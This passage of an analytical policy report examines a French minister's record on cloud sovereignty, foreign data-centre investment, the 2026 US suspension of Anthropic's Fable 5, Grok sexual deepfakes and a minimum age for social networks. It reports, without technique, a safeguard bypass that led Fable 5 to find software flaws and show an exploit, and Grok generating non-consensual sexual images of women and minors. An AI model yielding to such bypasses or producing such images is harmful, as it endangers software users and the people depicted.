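| European software | Neither | Would fail, since the core software is Google's |

Her defence of S3NS therefore relied on ownership, which she left off both lists four months later.

The 95 per cent is a good answer to the legal danger, because a French company under French control is much harder for an American court to reach. An order addressed to Google should also produce nothing if Google has no access to the data. ANSSI qualified a service that S3NS operates, so Lopez-Liguori was wrong to suggest that the agency had approved the use of Google itself to store sensitive data.

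Ownership does very little to reduce technical dependence, because Google writes the software and its updates. If the US government forbade Google to supply them, S3NS could probably keep the existing version running for a time, but it would gradually fall behind on security fixes and new functions. Google could also ask for more money when the contract is renewed. SecNumCloud does not remove these dangers, which are the second and third on Amiel's list.

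When Chatelain asked about foreign money in data centres at the same hearing, Le Hénanff replied that sovereignty depends on "the technology that equips the machine" (translated). S3NS falls short by her own standard, so she went too far in claiming that it raised no concern about sovereignty. It is still a clear improvement for an organisation that would otherwise buy directly from Google or Microsoft, and she could have defended it on those grounds.

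### Foreign money for French data centres

France has committed 2.5 billion euros of public money to its national AI strategy since 2018. Stéphane Travert, who chaired the January hearing, contrasted this with the several billion dollars a year that the American federal government spends on civilian AI research alone. Le Hénanff answered that the state had started the process but could not pay for everything, and pointed to the 109 billion euros of investment announced at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

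The 109 billion is private money, and much of it has only been promised. In January she described the whole sum as investment in data centres. In May she said that 90 billion was for data centres, and cited a United Nations report that put investors' commitments so far at 69 billion of the total, including 25 billion for data centres. Nine of the twelve main projects had secured a site. Five sites were to get a grid connection in three or four years instead of the usual ten.

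Le Hénanff argues that people confuse investors with operators. A foreign fund that pays for a building does not gain access to the data inside it, and SecNumCloud can protect sensitive data regardless of who financed the building. This is correct, but Chatelain and her fellow Green Nicolas Bonnet were asking who owns the machines and who provides the services that run on them. Chatelain described a project in her constituency in which Emirati investors would pay for and own the machines. When Le Hénanff answered Bonnet by talking about investment, Chatelain told her that she had now made the same mistake twice.

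Le Hénanff and Chatelain returned to the subject in May. Le Hénanff listed projects including a 50-billion-euro one by MGX, an Emirati investment fund, and others by Amazon and the French group Iliad. The distinction between investors and operators does not help with Amazon, which is both. Chatelain pointed out that an Amazon data centre in France provides computing power for an American company's business, and asked what would guarantee European companies access to the new capacity. Le Hénanff named no such guarantee. She said that French digital sovereignty was at stake, "or at least the protection of our data" (translated), but her evidence supports only the narrower claim about data protection.

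### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 a US government order led to the sudden cut-off of two American AI models. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyber-defence partners. Three days later the US government forbade any foreign national to use either, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would switch both models off for all customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Older Anthropic models stayed available.

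Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the restrictions to a way round the model's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. The technique led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

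Well before then, Xavier Albertini, a deputy from Le Hénanff's party, had told the Assembly that cybersecurity was a pretext for American domination. Anthropic's account suggests a more limited motive. It describes a disputed security measure that the US government withdrew once it was satisfied with the safeguards. The motive made little difference to a French company that had built its work around Fable 5.

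Le Hénanff was optimistic, telling RTL on 15 June that the suspension would allow Europe to "reduce its technological dependencies" (translated). It strengthened her case, because a cut-off was no longer theoretical and neither SecNumCloud nor a data centre on French soil would have kept Fable 5 running. But the suspension gave Europe only a motive to build alternatives, without the means to do so, and that motive weakens when the service comes back within three weeks. franceinfo's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) judged that the immediate consequences were limited and that the worry was about the future.

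The French AI and Digital Council (CIANum), an advisory body, was more pessimistic. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the decision as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. Sobhan (2026) soon provided some support for this view, reporting in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

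In response, Lescure told deputies that the prime minister was adding 650 million euros to France 2030 for research, infrastructure and companies. That is about a quarter of the public money committed to the AI strategy since 2018, a substantial increase by French standards but small compared with private investment in data centres. He also announced that the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with ChapsVision, a French one.

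Chatelain had asked Le Hénanff about this change in May, noting that Germany had already chosen ChapsVision. Le Hénanff replied that she did not know the Palantir file, that her ministry did not intervene in the choices of others, and that the committee should ask the interior ministry. Less than a month later, an American decision about a different company prompted the government to make the change she had declined to recommend.

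### The "third way" and her critics

According to Public Sénat, Le Hénanff defended a French "third way" in AI that does not depend on American and Chinese models when she appeared before the Senate's economic affairs committee on 4 November 2026. She also called again for a European preference backed by public purchasing. In May she had said the "third way" was about values, meaning technology that serves people, is transparent and ethical, and respects the environment.

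Since autumn 2025 the French state has been deploying an AI assistant that uses models from Mistral and runs on a SecNumCloud service from Outscale, both French companies. About 10,000 officials were testing it in May. It could not be switched off by an American order the way Fable 5 was. But France still depends on foreign chips. In January René Pilato, of the radical left, observed that without Nvidia's American chips France would have to turn to Huawei's Chinese ones. Le Hénanff conceded that she would be lying if she promised independence throughout the sector. She said the aim was to limit dependence at each link in the supply chain and, where that was impossible, to protect networks and data.

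More broadly, Pilato said that France had become a "vassal" (translated) of the American technology companies, and that ministries' use of the state's own sovereign clouds had stuck at 5 per cent. Amiel's 62 per cent describes purchases, so the two figures are compatible, but Pilato's is much less flattering. Karim Benbrahim, a Socialist, told Le Hénanff that he had heard nothing in her programme that would really change the situation, and asked for one decision that would. She did not name one, but answered that France was catching up in the cloud and was well placed in AI and quantum computing.

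Sophie-Laurence Roy of the far-right Rassemblement national argued in May that public buyers should choose only French companies and products, because anything else exposed France to American or Chinese law. Le Hénanff's most convincing argument was on this point. She said French start-ups need customers in Germany, Spain and beyond, and would die if they had only the French market. If every European government bought only from its own country's companies, French suppliers would lose those customers.

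Free-market critics doubt that the state can do much good here, and Messéant raises this doubt in asking what a minister for AI is for. Electron Libre's *Fable 5 when reality catches up with European talk of sovereignty* makes a related complaint that Europe has plenty of strategies, plans and rhetoric but lacks technological results. Le Hénanff's own record is open to the same criticism, because her observatory, the Franco-German definition and the industry pact are all preparation. The clearest changes of supplier came from elsewhere in the state, such as the DGSI's move away from Palantir and the national health data platform's choice in April of the French provider Scaleway to replace Microsoft. She can fairly answer that a junior minister does not sign those contracts, and that companies need a definition and a market before they can deliver results.

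*Cyberattaques* (Bador-Fritche, 2026) reported on 30 November that the Senate was opening a six-month inquiry into the state's security failings and the extent of France's digital dependence. The centrist senator Nathalie Goulet proposed the inquiry.

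## Sexual deepfakes, platform liability and a minimum age for social networks

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and it often produced sexual deepfakes, realistic fake sexual images that AI makes from a real person's picture. According to *French authorities investigate AI ‘undressing’ deepfakes on X* (Paganini, 2026), hundreds of women and teenagers reported images of themselves, and users shared thousands on the network. Some showed minors in minimal clothing, which a post on Grok's account blamed on lapses in its safeguards.

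Centre Hubertine Auclert, a French gender equality organisation, cites research from 2023 in which 98 per cent of deepfakes online were pornographic and 99 per cent of the people targeted were women.

On 2 January Le Hénanff, Lescure and Aurore Bergé, the minister for equality, reported the images to the public prosecutor, according to the government statement that Bitdefender quotes. They used article 40 of the code of criminal procedure, which requires officials to report offences they learn of in their work. They also alerted Pharos, the police platform for illegal online content, to get the images removed quickly. Reuters' *French ministers report Grok's sex-related content on the X platform to prosecutors* (2026) adds that they asked the regulator Arcom to check whether X was complying with EU law. The deputies Arthur Delaporte, a Socialist, and Éric Bothorel alerted prosecutors the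 same day.

At the hearing on 13 January, Louise Morel asked Le Hénanff what the law provided and which penalties would deter the platforms. Le Hénanff called the situation "unacceptable", said the government went to court over every incident, and added, "There is no impunity" (both translated). She cited a penalty of three years in prison and a 75,000 euro fine for sexual deepfakes. She did not answer Morel's question about how the government would make AI companies obtain people's consent before using their data.

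Cyrielle Chatelain asked why the minister still used X and whether doing so was compatible with French values. According to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale, Le Hénanff replied that she was on X but did not use its generative AI. This avoided the question, since Chatelain had called the network itself harmful.

The criminal case has gone well beyond the ministers' report. Prosecutors added the complaints about Grok to an investigation of X they had opened in January 2025. On 3 February 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office announced a search of X's French premises and summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, the network's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews in April (Parquet de Paris, 2026). On 6 May it asked investigating judges to take over, and it wants them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. The suspected offences include complicity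 in possessing child sexual abuse images, spreading sexual deepfakes, unlawful data collection and the use of Grok to deny crimes against humanity.

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X over Grok on 26 January. Neither case had led to a widely reported final decision by early December.

### Three laws for one image

The three main laws apply to different people and companies.

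| Who may be liable | Law | Conduct it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who shares the image | French criminal code | Showing a sexual deepfake to others without the subject's consent | Three years in prison and 75,000 euros if published online |
| The platform | DSA | Ignoring reports, or failing to assess and reduce systemic risks | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| The company behind the AI tool | AI Act, as amended by the AI Omnibus | Offering a "nudifier", or a tool without reasonable safeguards against this use | The higher of 35 million euros and 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |

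Le Hénanff's figure is correct, but only for publication online. Article 226-8-1 of the criminal code, which the SREN law added in 2024, sets a maximum of two years in prison and a 60,000-euro fine for showing a sexual deepfake to the public or to a third party. Publishing it online raises the maximum to the penalty she cited. The article does not cover a person who makes such an image of an adult and shows it to nobody.

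Suppose a man takes a colleague's holiday photograph, asks a chatbot to show her naked and posts the result on X. She can file a criminal complaint against him. The police must establish who controls the account, which may be difficult if he used a false name, and prosecutors must show that he published the image without her consent. A conviction would punish him but would not by itself remove copies that others have made.

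She can report the image to X for removal under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes large platforms answerable for illegal content and systemic risks. X is not automatically liable for everything its users post, but it can become liable if it ignores her report. Arcom warned X of this on 15 January, according to MLex's *X warned by French media regulator on Grok’s sexualized images* (2026). If X refuses to remove the image, she can ask for a human review and complain to Arcom if X does not provide one.

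The Commission has the broader task of establishing whether X assessed the risk that Grok would produce such images and took adequate steps to reduce it. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) places these duties in articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. A fine on these grounds could change how X runs Grok for everyone, but it would not compensate the colleague.

The third law applies to the chatbot's provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the AI Omnibus, bans tools intended to produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans a general-purpose tool if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A single chance output would therefore not breach the ban, but a request that repeatedly produces such images could. Possible safeguards include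 training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. If people get around these safeguards, the provider has to respond.

This ban took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the Grok affair began. The Commission's original proposal did not include it. The Council and the European Parliament both added it in their negotiating positions, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported the addition because the DSA deals mainly with how such content spreads on platforms. Le Hénanff did not mention the ban when she welcomed the AI Omnibus in her opening statement on 20 May.

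Even with all three laws in force, she promised too much when she ruled out impunity. The EU ban covers only realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it leaves out the bikini pictures Morel had described to her. A French court might still consider such a picture sexual, depending on how it presents the woman. The man in the example could also escape punishment if he kept a naked image to himself, because the AI Act's rules for users generally exclude private, non-professional activity. But merely possessing such an image can be a crime if it shows a minor.

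### The fine on X and the argument about elections

Le Hénanff wants the Commission to enforce the DSA more firmly. On 20 May she told the committee of inquiry on digital dependence that France expected the Commission to use all its tools "without trembling" (translated) against platforms that broke the rules. She said it had done so with X and had to continue. She also praised its "real effort" (translated), though several of the committee's witnesses had called it too lenient.

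Her example was the 120 million euro fine the Commission imposed on X in December 2025, the first under the DSA. The Commission found that X's blue tick deceived users, because anyone could pay for what looked like proof of identity, and that X lacked transparency, because its database of advertisements was inadequate and it obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. The fine did not concern Grok. It showed that the Commission was willing to punish an American platform, but it is weaker evidence that the Commission will act against harmful content, which requires judging whether a company did enough to reduce a risk.

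Enforcement also had diplomatic consequences. In January the Socialist deputy Karim Benbrahim pointed out that the Trump administration had barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four other supporters of regulation from entering the United States. He said the lack of a concrete French or European response showed weakness. Le Hénanff replied that the government was not backing down, had got content removed and had asked for some platforms to be closed. She did not say how France would respond to the entry bans.

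Elections are part of her case for firmness. She told the committee of inquiry that the large platforms were no longer just technical intermediaries but "architects of opinion" (translated). According to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale, she also said that foreign digital interference targets France more than any other EU country. She said that 44 per cent of French people get news from social networks every day. A fifth of the population, and 54 per cent of those under 25, get their news mainly from social networks, video platforms or AI tools.

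These figures show that platforms could have great influence, especially on young voters, but they do not measure how much a platform's choice of posts changes anyone's opinion or vote. Researchers need data from the platforms to find out, so the transparency rules behind the fine on X are more useful for her argument about elections than they first appear. She wants new guidelines in the short term to make the DSA easier to apply, and later wants platforms to take more responsibility for how they design their algorithms. Only the guidelines could realistically help before France's presidential election in 2027.

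### A minimum age of 15

Protecting minors is the other main part of her policy on platforms. She wants a "digital majority", a minimum age of 15 for using social networks. In January she told deputies that the government was preparing a bill and working with Spain, Cyprus, Denmark, Ireland and other countries with similar aims.

Parliament instead used a bill by the deputy Laure Miller. Le Hénanff and the education minister presented it to the Assembly on 26 January (Assemblée nationale, *1re séance du lundi 26 janvier 2026*, 2026, contents list). The Conseil d'État advised on the original version, which combined a ban for children under 15 with a digital curfew for those aged 15 to 18.

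Parliament had already passed a law on a digital majority in 2023, but the government had not notified the European Commission of it, which EU law required, and it never took effect. This time the government sent the text to the Commission in April 2026 and waited for an answer.

The EU's DSA already sets common duties for platforms, and many of the largest have their European headquarters in Ireland, outside the reach of French regulators. France can try to set a minimum age, but it cannot freely add its own obligations for those companies. In July the Commission found the bill not fully compatible with EU law. Clubic's *Bruxelles retoque la loi sur les réseaux sociaux* (2026) identifies the DSA and the role the bill gave Arcom as the problems.

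A joint committee of deputies and senators then removed the duty on platforms to verify ages and the regulator's power to act against those that did not, according to PPC Land's *France bans under 15s from social media but cuts age verification clause* (2026). The remaining text banned children under 15 from social networks, with exceptions for online encyclopedias, educational or scientific directories, and some open-source platforms. The ban was to apply to new accounts from 1 September 2026 and to existing ones from January 2027. On 21 July the Senate approved the text by 243 votes to 2 and the Assembly by 279 to 81, according to CADE Project's *French Parliament approves social media ban for children under 15* (2026).

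Julie Groffe-Charrier, a legal scholar at Université Paris-Saclay, said the rewriting had largely reduced the law to a statement of principle. France could enforce little of it by itself, but the Commission could in theory have used the DSA to press platforms to apply the French age, because its July 2025 guidelines recommend that they verify ages where national law validly sets a minimum. The law would then have depended on the same enforcement that Le Hénanff was asking the Commission to strengthen.

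### The constitutional objection

The ban never came into force. Radical-left and Socialist deputies challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect. Delaporte, who had alerted prosecutors to the Grok images, was one of the deputies. On 14 August the Council struck down the article containing the ban.

The Conseil constitutionnel accepted that protecting children from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud could justify limits on access, but it objected to the breadth of this ban. Its *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026) found that the ban could extend to messaging applications, online games with social functions and services for mutual help, even if no one had shown that they were dangerous. The law also gave parents no way to authorise a service and took no account of a child's age or maturity. The Conseil concluded that the ban restricted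 free expression disproportionately.

It also found a breach of privacy. To keep out a 14-year-old, a network has to check adults too, and the law set no conditions or limits for these checks. A network can ask for a date of birth, which a child can easily falsify, estimate age from a face or from behaviour, or require proof such as an identity document. Proof is more accurate but can expose more data. A separate service can reduce this risk by checking the document and telling the network only whether the user is old enough. French law would still have had to specify who may do this and what data they may keep. Bothorel had raised the practical side of this problem in May, when he warned about data leaks.

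The government sent a new bill to Brussels on 14 September. It would let 13- to 15-year-olds use social networks with their parents' permission, according to Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux* (2026). *Écrans des adolescents* (Leduc, 2026) describes a shift from blocking whole platforms to removing addictive features. Both changes are a direct response to the Council's decision.

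Three days later the Commission proposed a regulation, the EU Kids Act, which would set a minimum age across the Union. *L'UE veut interdire les réseaux sociaux aux mineurs* (Boero, 2026) describes a ban for children under 13. The regulation would create the common European rule that Le Hénanff has long preferred, but it may delay the French one. By the end of October the Commission had asked Austria to wait at least a year before introducing a ban for children under 14. *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux mineurs* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the same freeze covers all national plans that compete with the EU proposal, and that France is not guaranteed an exception. The Commission's answer on the French bill is due by 15 December 2026.

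### Would a minimum age work?

Most large networks already set a minimum age of 13, with little effect. A committee report of the Assemblée nationale found that 67 per cent of primary school pupils had accounts, and that only 7 per cent of pupils in lower secondary school had none. These figures are a good argument for real age checks, because the current rule relies on children's honesty. They also suggest that many parents either do not know about the accounts or accept them, and parents who accept them might help their children get round a stricter rule.

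Louis Boyard, a radical-left deputy, said that two thirds of young people in Australia had got round that country's ban, some with VPNs, which can make a user appear to be abroad. If his figure is right, the ban still kept a third of them off social networks, and the ban may matter more for children who have not yet joined. Delaporte objected that France had still not defined how to check ages a few weeks before its law was due to take effect.

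There is stronger evidence that social networks cause harm than that a minimum age would reduce it. A committee of the Sénat thought that many studies now supported the view that certain networks are harmful, but it had doubts about a blanket ban. Lisa Belluco, a Green deputy, told Le Hénanff in January that a minimum age was a rather thin answer to the harm that screens do to children. The minister replied that it was "a first step" (translated) and that the various measures should be combined in a larger bill.

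When parliament passed the law in July, she said that France was leading the way in Europe. According to *France : l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux moins de 15 ans* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, she cited as evidence reports that pupils were more attentive and concentrated better without mobile phones. This supports restrictions on phones at school, which were also part of Miller's bill, but does little to show whether a 14-year-old is better off without an account at home.

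Grégoire Borst, a professor of developmental psychology at Université Paris Cité, expects a ban alone to have limited effects and also wants the platforms' algorithms audited. In the January debate, the Socialist deputy Ayda Hadizadeh proposed banning interfaces that push minors to scroll endlessly. The September bill comes closer to their approach and to Le Hénanff's demand that platforms take responsibility for their design. The bill would also protect teenagers whose parents let them join. But rules on design place duties on platforms, and this is the area where France has the least freedom to act without the EU.
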